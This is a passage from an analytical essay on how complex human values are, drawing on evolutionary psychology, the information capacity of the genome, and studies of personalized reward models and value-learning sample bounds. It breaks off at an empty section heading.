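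Value questionnaires could work in the same way. If one person rates family security 7 and another rates it 4, the difference may come from how strongly each reacts when a relative is in danger. The ratings don't measure how either person recognizes a relative or decides what counts as danger. In terms of the chain rule, that mechanism belongs to the shared part of the description, and the strength of each person's reaction to the personal part.

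Another commenter complains that the unity of humankind is uninformative. Pity, for example, can range from zero to some unknown maximum, so knowing that people feel pity does not tell us how much a particular person will feel. That is true, but the amount is only one number, and someone who had never met a human would also need to know what causes pity and what people do when they feel it.

A factor does not even have to correspond to a setting. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a mechanism that makes people aggressive when aggression is likely to work. Large, strong people will then be more aggressive than small, weak ones. Since size and strength are heritable, aggressiveness will be heritable too, even though the mechanism is identical in everyone. If several other mechanisms also respond to a person's strength, the behaviours they produce will be correlated, and a psychologist who measures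 them will find a factor. Tooby and Cosmides consider this the most plausible explanation for groups of personality traits that vary together in a useful way. A single chemical, such as an endorphin, could also produce a factor by affecting many otherwise unrelated mechanisms. In either case, a dozen complicated mechanisms could produce one factor.

### Personality differences that natural selection may maintain

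Some differences between people may be useful in themselves. In frequency-dependent selection, a trait becomes more advantageous the rarer it is, so natural selection neither makes it universal nor eliminates it. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to an economy in which it may pay to become a baker if everybody else is a farmer.

Hunt and Jaeggi (2022), in *Specialised minds*, argue that this and similar processes are too important for personality differences to be treated as mere noise. Some male sunfish and garter snakes, for example, get to mate by imitating females. Hunt and Jaeggi think that human groups also reward people for filling different roles. They add that selection can maintain a continuous range of types that depends on many genes, as well as two or three distinct types. They exclude some conditions from this explanation, such as chronic, highly debilitating forms of schizophrenia,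 which they consider too rare because most hunter-gatherer bands would not have had a single case.

Tooby and Cosmides proposed three tests for claims of this kind. Several traits must vary together, the combination must make adaptive sense, and its advantage must shrink as it becomes more common, in a way that matches the proportions found in real populations. In 1990 they knew of no personality traits that passed all three. The evidence that some differences are useful is probably better now, but a useful difference can still be a difference of degree. Even if natural selection maintains a range from cautious to bold, everyone may have the same machinery for judging risks. The unity argument would be in doubt if some people had a large set of interdependent genes that other people lacked. Recombination would break up such a set unless its genes were so close together on a chromosome that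 children inherited them as a unit. Tooby and Cosmides report that nobody had observed this in humans for even 20 such genes.

Later genetic work has also cast doubt on their expectation that most inherited differences are neutral, neither helping nor harming reproduction on balance. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, researchers no longer find this plausible because personality affects survival, mating and reproduction. One alternative is that mildly harmful mutations arise faster than selection can remove them. Each person inherits about 70 new mutations, and mental traits depend on thousands of genes, each with a very small effect. Consistent with this, *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a population in Paraguay, cites evidence that rare variants may account for most of the genetic influence on personality.

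*Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes* gives a reason not to dismiss neutrality altogether. The human genome has about eight million common variants, far too many for selection to maintain, so most probably became common by chance. Selection could still maintain some of the variants that affect personality, since this reasoning applies to the genome as a whole. But the unity argument does not depend on whether it does, because we would expect thousands of small genetic effects if people differ mainly in degree.

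### People who lack a common trait

"Universal" has to mean "nearly universal" here, because some people seem to lack some of these traits. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who can correctly say what is honourable or just but don't feel motivated to act on it. He thinks they are missing some of the usual social instincts. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, since a single mutation can disable a complex adaptation. A mechanism could also appear absent because it has a very high threshold.

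Rare exceptions to a shared trait add little variance to a survey. If 99% of respondents rate an item 6 and 1% rate it 1, the variance is only about 0.25, compared with about 1.35 in the earlier rough estimate for Schwartz's value types. Yet these exceptions can reveal more about the underlying psychological mechanisms than ordinary differences do. Tooby and Cosmides compare genetic differences to brain injuries, which help researchers learn what the damaged part was for. If some people know what honesty requires but do not care about it, the knowledge and the caring must be at least partly separate, which a survey of people who all have both would not show.

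### Values that people learn

When a reader asked whether the argument also applies to ideas, Yudkowsky answered that it does not, because people can make many coordinated changes to an idea at once. Learning also does not shuffle ideas the way reproduction shuffles genes. A convert can learn an entire religious law, with thousands of interdependent rules, from one teacher, even if the neighbours have never heard of them. Groups can therefore differ in complicated ways, and the unity argument gives no reason to expect people to share the values they learn.

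People can also share complicated abilities that they did not inherit. The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, accepts that adult brains have specialised parts but argues that experience produces most of the specialisation. Young infants are especially attentive to any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and do not prefer real faces to them. Almost everyone later becomes expert at recognising faces, because almost everyone grows up surrounded by them. Buller compares this with the immune system, where people inherit the ability to make antibodies but not the particular antibodies they make.

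According to Buller, the inherited part of the mind consists of a very adaptable brain and a fairly small number of learning biases. He contrasts this with Tooby and Cosmides's later estimate that the mind contains hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms. People everywhere could have much the same minds under either account, so evidence that a trait is universal does little to settle which is right.

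### What a list of universals shows

The anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than a hundred traits found in every culture that anthropologists have studied. People everywhere have a sense of humour, tell stories, hold marriage rituals, make promises, keep secrets and become sexually jealous. Yudkowsky remarks that an anthropologist who found a new tribe would hardly bother to report that its members tell stories, though the stories themselves might be worth recording.

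The list is good evidence that these traits are present everywhere, but not that they are complex. Each entry is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a hundred entries provide at most a hundred bits to someone who already knows what a joke or a promise is. The entries don't include what makes a joke funny or when it is acceptable to break a promise. The finding that people across societies approve of seven kinds of cooperation has the same limitation.

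We also can't count the inherited mechanisms by counting the entries. Byrnes points out that nobody should expect innate brain circuits to correspond one to one with English words for emotions and drives. Several mechanisms may contribute to sexual jealousy, and one mechanism may contribute to several entries. Some universals may need no special mechanism. For example, people everywhere presumably store water in containers that open at the top, which gravity is enough to explain.

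### How much the genome could hold

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome takes at most

*3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes*.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gives a figure of three gigabytes for the size of the genome, or one byte per base pair. Even 750 megabytes is far more than the genome could contain about values, since the genome has to cover the entire body. Marblestone, a neuroscientist, notes that people have a good deal in common genetically with yeast, because much of the genome is needed just for working cells.

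The limit on the inherited instructions does not quite apply to the newborn child, because development also relies on stable features of the environment, as Tooby and Cosmides stress. A full description of a newborn's brain would also have to include whatever the developing brain takes from the egg cell and the womb.

A person can have zero, one or two copies of each of the eight million common variants, so recording the number takes at most about 1.6 bits per variant. If we already know the common genome and where the variants are, we can specify all of one person's common variants in at most about 1.6 megabytes, less than 1/400 of the limit for the whole genome. Rare variants would add to this. As in the invented population with the random key, a little information is enough to distinguish one person from the rest, but here nobody knows how much of the shared or personal part of the genome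 affects what people value.

Byrnes looks at the brain to judge how large the inherited part is. He calls the hypothalamus and brainstem the Steering Subsystem, which makes up less than 10% of the brain's volume and contains innate drives and reactions. The rest is the Learning Subsystem, which starts out producing random output and learns from experience. He compares the innate part to the "business logic" in company software, such as rules about which form to attach to a tax return. In the brain, a rule might be that an undernourished animal should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, become less fertile and feel less pain.

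Byrnes has estimated, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program) for the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. Patel similarly imagines that the brain's reward function, the set of rules that determine which experiences it treats as good or bad, would take about a thousand lines of Python.

If there are 3,000 lines of 40 characters each, with eight bits per character, the total is about a million bits, or 120 kilobytes. That is more than 6,000 times smaller than the limit for the genome. But a line of pseudocode can stand for a lot of real code. In one of Byrnes's examples, an animal reacts if its senses meet certain criteria for leaning over a precipice. A working program would have to include those criteria, which could be much longer than the line that mentions them. The estimate also leaves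 out the brainstem, which also has innate rules.

Recent maps of brain cells support the division into two subsystems and suggest that the innate part is fairly intricate. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review atlases of the mouse brain that identify thousands of distinct cell populations. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has many more neurons but fewer types. Chen and Macosko propose that the deep regions need so many types because each innate behaviour requires its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, involves dozens of muscles and has to be coordinated with breathing. But swallowing is not a value, and the number of cell types does not give the number of bits, so the atlases do not show whether Byrnes's estimate is about right or much too low.

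### Why these limits do not cover learned values

Most of the things people say they care about are not innate. Byrnes argues that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt, grades or popularity. Wanting to get out of debt comes from innate drives together with a great deal of learning.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) explains that an innate reaction to insults has to become attached to whatever pattern of brain activity represents being insulted. The genome cannot specify that pattern, because it depends on what the person learns. Marblestone gives himself as an example. He would be embarrassed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. Evolution may have given people a tendency to feel shame in front of important members of their group, but it could not have built in anything about podcasts.

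If a person's values come from inherited instructions and experience, the chain rule gives the limit

*K(values) ≤ K(inherited instructions) + K(experience) + a small term*.

The genome limits only the first of these. The brain's storage capacity gives a sense of scale for the second. According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, usually assumed to be the strengths of connections between neurons. A trillion parameters with one bit each could hold 125 gigabytes, more than 160 times the genome's limit, although only some of that would concern values.

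Chen and Macosko compare the steering part of the brain with the reward in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from a score of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The comparison is helpful but could mislead us about description length. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and needed almost no outside information, so a short program containing the rules, the reward and the learning method could reproduce its elaborate strategies, given enough computing power. But a child learns from parents, friends, books and accidents, so a program that reproduced the child's values would have to include whatever those experiences contributed.

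Nearly everyone shares much of this experience, including most of what teaches people the meaning of "honest" or "loyal", so the genome does not limit the shared content of human values either. If only the innate drives are really values, and everything else is a means of satisfying them, a few thousand lines might be a fair first guess at the complexity of human values. But then keeping a promise to a dead friend would also have to be a means to some innate reward, and people who keep such promises rarely see it that way.

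## Reward models that separate shared from personal preferences

Nobody can measure how many bits experience has added to a person's values, but we can easily count the parameters in the neural networks that AI researchers fit to people's choices between chatbot answers. Some of these networks have one large set of parameters that everybody shares and a very small set for each person. They are probably the closest anyone has come to dividing real preferences into the shared and personal terms of the chain rule.

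### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. AI developers use the scores to train chatbots. They usually train the reward model itself on choices in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses have scores *r₁* and *r₂*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

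*1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))*.

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the logarithm of one divided by its predicted probability. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits needed to record the choice for someone who already has the model. If the model gives a response a 73% chance, recording that the person picked it takes 0.45 bits, and recording that they picked the other takes 1.9 bits. Without a model, every choice takes one bit.

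Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. If both responses are equally polite, we can't learn from the choice how much people value politeness. But preferences that everybody shares do not cancel out. If a thousand people all prefer an honest answer to a dishonest one, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score the honest answer higher, even though those choices have no variance for a factor analysis to explain.

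### Eight numbers per person

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices and gives a response the same score no matter who reads it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, a chatbot trained with such a model can always disappoint the 49%.

In 2025 several groups proposed much the same remedy. The version by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, computes the score that user *u* gives to response *y* to prompt *x* as

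*r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · w_u*.

Here *e(x, y)* is an embedding of the prompt and response, a list of 4,096 numbers from a large pretrained network called the backbone. *V* is a table with 4,096 rows and, say, eight columns. Multiplying the embedding by *V* gives eight intermediate scores, and the eight weights in *w_u* determine how much each score counts for this user.

Suppose there were only two columns, one for detail and one for warmth. A response that scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth would get 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 from a user who mostly wants detail, and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from one who mostly wants warmth. Real columns have no labels, and the researchers decide how many there are.

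| Part of the model | Who it applies to | Numbers | Size at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | everybody | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |
| Table *V* | everybody | 32,768 | 66 kilobytes |
| Weights *w_u* | one person | 8 | 16 bytes |

The table resembles the one-factor population with the random key, where about 1,138 bits were shared and one was personal. But the researchers chose the proportions in the table, so a model can have eight personal numbers even if people's preferences differ in a thousand ways.

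Barreto and colleagues want the shared parameters to far outnumber the personal ones. Developers can collect plenty of choices from many people in advance, but a new user will answer only a few questions, too few to fit many numbers. Their reward-feature model adapts a network of two billion parameters and was tested with up to 128 numbers per user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several other methods that assume a low-dimensional personal part. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) replace fitted personal weights with facts about the user, such as age and education, so every fitted number is shared.

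We can judge whether a short personal code is enough by how well these models predict people's choices. Barreto and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 possible users, so 13 bits specify one exactly. After seeing ten choices by a new user, a model with 32 personal numbers predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. The test shows that the method can find differences researchers have built in, but not how much real people differ.

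### A population term and a personal term

A single set of weights for each user mixes what that user shares with everyone else and what is peculiar to them. To separate the two, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the weights as

*w_u = w̄ + δ_u*,

where *w̄* is the same for everybody and *δ_u* is the user's personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population. The difference in accuracy between this model and the full one shows what the personal terms contribute.

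They also allow negative weights, so one user can like exactly what another dislikes. In LoRe, a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so with only one column, all users have identical preferences.

Eldagla and colleagues used two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, many deliberately about values or controversial topics, and rated the responses of 21 language models on a slider. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each time picked one response out of four. The analysis covered 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment,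 the latter with a median of 225 pairs of responses each.

On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model picked the preferred response in 64.0% of test pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition raised this by 3.0 percentage points. Setting the personal terms to zero then changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the population term.

Eldagla and colleagues found the personal terms no more useful when they removed the fitting procedure's penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed those terms, or when they looked only at people with at least 200 pairs. The population term worked as well for 60 new users as for the original users, and fitting a personal term to between 5 and 50 of a new user's choices never improved on it.

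### A formatting error in the earlier results

Personal weights had looked much more useful in 2025. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, while a pooled model fitted to the same embeddings predicted 62.5%.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code, they found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response in the network's input. The punctuation alone was enough to identify the rejected response. Accuracy on new pairs was about 98% with the error and about 59% when both responses had the same format. Citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, they report that this error accounts for the higher published figures.

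The corrected LoRe still did worse on Community Alignment than the pretrained reward model it started from. It correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only about 61% of new choices by the same people, so it had largely memorised the training choices.

### Planting preferences to test the method

If a method finds no personal differences, either there are none or the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore ran two controls in which they knew the differences existed.

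In the first, 60 simulated users with different likes and dislikes judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. For 37% of the pairs, at least one user preferred the first response and another preferred the second, so no single set of scores could fit everyone. The direction the method fitted to a user predicted that user's choices far better than another user's direction did, with an average advantage of 0.40 in accuracy. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same comparison gave an advantage of about zero. (Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to the correct direction.)

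The second control used the real embeddings from PRISM. The researchers picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and planted a new one that was opposite in two groups of users. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

But the planted difference was very large. At the weaker of the two strengths tested, the preferred and rejected responses differed along the chosen direction by half the typical distance between two embeddings. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, a real pair typically differs by only about 1/64 of the distance between its two embeddings (64 is the square root of 4,096), so the planted difference was about 32 times the usual size. The control rules out strong differences of opinion along a single direction, but a real difference in values could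 be much weaker.

### Why real differences might not show up

People's choices are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If the two answers are independent, this limits how well any model can do. Someone who follows a fixed preference 80% of the time will repeat a choice with probability

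*0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68*,

so even a perfect model of these ten people would predict at most 80% of their choices. The limit is lower if some comparisons are harder than others. We can't simply apply the figure to other datasets, but it makes an accuracy of 67% look less poor, and leaves less room for personal terms to improve on it. Removing a few careless participants would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistency in one set of harm ratings varies gradually across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

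In PRISM, people also wrote their own prompts, so two participants hardly ever judged the same responses. If one person asked about abortion and another about gardening, their choices are poor evidence of how their values differ. For this reason, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) considered the original PRISM choices unusable for their low-rank method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They had language models play the participants and supply overlapping choices instead. Community Alignment has more overlap, with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered.

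The responses matter as well as the prompts. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday prompts, with responses written to represent opposite values, such as religious and secular condolences. People's choices varied widely within every country. Some of that variation must be due to chance, since each person's score on a dimension averaged only a handful of choices. Still, the 21 language models tested were far more uniform, and in English they nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. A religious participant who is offered four secular answers cannot express a preference for a religious one. Chatbots tend to leave out the answers on which people would disagree. Surveys have the opposite bias, because their designers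 tend to discard questions on which everyone agrees.

Community Alignment was designed to avoid this problem. Its creators instructed a model to write responses that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% in their tests. That makes the null result here more informative than the one on PRISM. But Eldagla and colleagues used only English data, which excluded the two thirds of choices in other languages and much of the difference between countries.

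The embeddings could also be at fault. They come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to make the model represent features that some people like and others dislike equally, because those preferences cancel out on average. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, personal weights fitted on top of a pooled model predicted no better than the pooled model alone, while a network trained from the start to distinguish between users did much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise finds that whether a description of the user helps a reward model depends on the backbone. This seems the most serious alternative to the conclusion that people hardly differ, since neither more data nor better prompts would help if the backbone had discarded the relevant features.

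### Studies that find useful personal terms

Other studies also find that fitted personal terms contribute little. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gave each user the parameters fitted to another user. For every trained method, including LoRe, this changed the quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, selected conversations from PRISM in which they expected people to disagree. A pooled reward model, which had more training data, predicted 64.3% of choices in these conversations, compared with 58.2% for the best of three earlier personalised models built on the same network. On another dataset, they used a language model to judge responses. Giving it a description of each user inferred from the user's past choices, together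 with some of those choices, improved its accuracy by up to 4.4 percentage points. When they added such descriptions to the pooled reward model, any gains were within the margin of error.

The most direct evidence that personal terms are useful comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. They asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, fitted personal weights to those choices, and used the weights to rewrite GPT-4o's answers. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the rewritten answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is a clear improvement, but the study compared the personalized answers only with the originals. Answers rewritten for the average volunteer might have done as well, in which case the gain came from something the volunteers shared. The features being weighted also came from simulated users who differed in seven attributes, such as whether they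 liked long or short answers, so the weights may describe tastes in writing more than values.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 960 participants, who answered questions about food or images. A method that learned from a few of each person's choices found responses that participants preferred to those found by simpler methods, both when they followed an assigned persona and when they followed their own preferences. The method chose a response to one question from a fixed set of 20 or 40 responses, which is easier than predicting what the same person will want in an unrelated conversation.

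Personal terms also help predict ratings in PRISM. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gave each participant two numbers, one to adjust for how generous their ratings are overall and one for how far apart they place good and bad responses. These reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. But for practically every participant, the adjustment leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it cannot improve predictions of which one they prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. The participants differed measurably, but mostly in how they used the rating slider. Demographics could not replace the two numbers. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained under 2% of the variance in generosity.

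These studies suggest that a short personal code can improve predictions in some settings, particularly for matters of style or for a single question. They don't show that eight numbers capture how one person's values differ from another's.

### How much the shared part contains

If we take the null result at face value, Community Alignment has no useful personal dimensions. Yet nobody could predict the choices with a program of a few lines. The table *V* and the weights are useless without the backbone. We would expect this if the reply to the disputed inference is right.

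As with the embedding model used on Schwartz's questionnaire, the size of the backbone (about 128 billion bits) is only a loose upper bound on what it encodes about values. Picking one response out of four provides at most two bits, so the 233,319 choices in Community Alignment contain at most about 467,000 bits (58 kilobytes), a tiny fraction of the backbone's size. Anything more that the network encodes about what people value must have come from other data, mainly the backbone's training text.

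A second way to count is to take the backbone as given and count only what must be added to it. Multiplying *V* by *w̄* gives a single direction of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 66,000 bits at 16 bits each. Even this is probably more than necessary. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the direction separately to two halves of a larger sample from Community Alignment, the two directions differed noticeably (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction). But the scores they produced correlated at 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. Many different lists of 4,096 numbers therefore predict choices nearly equally well, and a much shorter description might too.

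The shared direction also captures only a narrow sample of what people value. It aligned with features such as confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but aligned with "safety" and "values" no more than expected by chance. These labels are unreliable, because the direction for a concept depends on which language model wrote the examples that define it. The shared direction also did not transfer well between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself.

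So adding only a few kilobytes to a trained language model may be enough to predict about two thirds of people's choices between chatbot answers. Most of those choices are probably easier than a real moral dilemma. The remaining third reflects both random error and whatever the model has missed.

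## The 2026 argument that values must be low-dimensional

If such a small addition to a language model predicts most of people's choices, perhaps the values behind those choices are low-dimensional. Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, posted in January 2026, argues that they must be, because otherwise nobody could learn them.

Writers on alignment often worry that human values are complicated and inconsistent. Zarncke thinks coherent, explicit and stable values would be much worse if they had very many dimensions, because an observer would need an impossible amount of data to infer them. On this view, evolution has prevented that problem, because a small genetic change can have a limited effect on behaviour only if motivation passes through a few channels that carry little information. Zarncke doesn't commit to particular channels but has in mind something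 like the signals of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Everything that might matter to a person is compressed into *k* numbers, and behaviour depends on those. Because the compression loses information, one would expect people's wants to be inconsistent.

Zarncke is confident about the direction of the argument but not about the numbers, and reports spending a few hours on it. The argument applies only to evolved creatures. An AI might have no such bottleneck, in which case its values could be harder to infer than ours.

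One commenter doubts that the genetic bottleneck is needed, arguing that any learning algorithm as effective as the brain's must strongly favour simple solutions, and that this alone could push values some way towards simplicity. The commenter adds that coherent, explicit and stable values could also be simple, so Zarncke's opening contrast conflates separate properties.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

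Zarncke's numbers come from a theorem about machines that learn a task by watching an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes every situation by *k* features, each a number between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might be whether it is in the middle lane. The reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

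The learner watches *m* demonstrations and calculates how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average. It then looks for a way of acting that accumulates the same amounts. If it succeeds, it earns nearly the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

*m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)*.

Here *ε* is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's, and *δ* is the acceptable probability of failure. The discount factor *γ* sets how much the future counts. With *γ* = 0.9 the learner looks about ten steps ahead, and with *γ* = 0.99 about 100. Zarncke sets *ε* to 0.1 and *δ* to 0.05, which gives these figures:

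| | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (*γ* = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Long horizon (*γ* = 0.99) | 120 million | 21.2 billion |

Going from ten features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by 177. Zarncke concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

The arithmetic is right, but the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer. In one, a simulated agent moved around a grid with 64 features and the long horizon. At Zarncke's settings the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, yet the learner performed nearly as well as the expert after only a few. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner could imitate each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration of that style.

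Zarncke also describes *ε* = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but it is much stricter than that. The reward is at most 1 per step, so the total can reach 10 with the short horizon and 100 with the long one, and 0.1 is 1% of the first total and 0.1% of the second. If we allow a shortfall of 10% of the largest possible total, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000 features, with either horizon.

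Even the ratio of 177 comes mostly from a loose step in the proof. Abbeel and Ng require the combined error in all *k* features to be small, which forces each error to be smaller as *k* grows. But the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, have a bound without the *k* in front of the logarithm, and believe that the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If we ignore some smaller sources of error, their formula gives 191 million demonstrations for 1,000 features at Zarncke's long-horizon settings and 108 million for ten, so the ratio falls from 177 to 1.8. They assume that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad. Dropping that assumption roughly doubles the number of features, which hardly changes the logarithm.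 With the 10% tolerance as well, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough for 1,000 features.

Having fewer features can still reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Abbeel and Ng's learner needed fewer when they told it which of the 64 features carried any reward, usually about six. But the theorem gives no reason to think that values with 1,000 dimensions would be impossible to learn.

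### What *k* counts

Here, *k* is the number of weights the learner has to find. The formula contains no term for specifying the features, because the learner has them from the start.

The same values can have one dimension or billions, depending on which features someone has already built. Suppose an engineer supplies a single feature, "how good this situation is by human standards". Then *k* = 1, and the learner has almost nothing left to learn, because the feature already contains all of human value. At the other extreme, Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of situation and action could represent any reward function.

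Abbeel and Ng come close to the same point in a footnote. The true reward in driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but it is hard in practice to express happiness in terms of the situations the machine can observe. The features in their simulator were easy to define because a program can calculate which lane a car is in. A feature such as "kept a promise" also adds only 1 to *k*, but somebody has to specify what counts as a promise and when circumstances excuse breaking it.

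The theorem is also about matching behaviour. Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, and Syed and Schapire note that the apprentice will perform badly if the expert does. A machine that matched people's conduct this closely would break promises about as often as they do.

### Components that ignore which answer people preferred

Zarncke cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that preferences really have few dimensions. The researchers took about 550,000 pairs of chatbot responses, some judged by people and some by GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The resulting table has one row per pair of responses, not per person, and 2,048 or 4,096 columns, depending on the network.

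Luo and colleagues then used each principal component as a reward model, which they call a head. The smaller network's first head picked the better response in 73.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, about as often as a conventionally trained reward model (73.3%). Zarncke quotes their remark that most of the best heads come before number 40.

These components contain little information about what anyone prefers. If everybody had preferred the other response in every pair, each row of the table would change sign. But the covariance of two columns is an average of products, and a product stays the same when both of its factors change sign, so the covariance matrix and its components would be identical. Given the same embeddings, people who always chose the cruel answer would produce the same components as people who always chose the kind one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of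 a component is arbitrary, and they consider both directions when they turn a component into a preference.

So the components mainly describe how paired responses differ in the network's representation. The first one probably predicts choices well because both networks were already reward models, and training on preferences had made the embeddings of good and bad responses differ. The method also assumes that the rows average zero. If researchers subtract the average row to achieve this, they remove the typical difference between a preferred and a rejected response, which is what the choices have in common.

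The results don't point to about ten dimensions either. When Luo and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of heads to a few examples of a particular preference, such as one for humour, performance kept improving until they used about 100 heads. On five such preferences, the mixture was right 90.0% of the time with the smaller network, compared with 71.4% for a single trained head. But a mixture of 100 random directions reached 84.8%, which is nearly three quarters of the improvement. With the larger network, the components reached 93.1%, the better of two kinds of random direction 87.5%, and the single head 84.4%. The embeddings evidently contain much of what makes adaptation possible before anyone looks for components.

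### Four numbers for every token

Zarncke's other source, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), compares a small language model before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions. Chaudhury ran both versions on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then copied the tuned model's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) into one layer of the untuned model. This made the untuned model favour the preferred responses more strongly. Copying only the four largest components of the activations worked just as well, with an average effect of 161.6 against 160.3 for the full copy.

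The rows of this table are tokens, the words and fragments of words in the 80 pairs. The copy contains four numbers for every token, and the tuned model has to process the text to calculate them. The untuned model's remaining layers then have to turn those numbers into predictions about words. Four components are enough to transfer information between two models that can both already process English, but this doesn't show that four are enough to describe what that information is about.

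Chaudhury also leaves unclear how much of the activations' variance the four components explain, giving about 15% in the text but a "variance ratio" of 0.986 in a table. Chaudhury does not mention subtracting the average activation first, so one of the four components may largely represent that average, as happens with other uncentred data. The experiment covers one pair of models and one dataset, and Chaudhury warns that other models or more varied prompts might give different results.

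### One direction for evil

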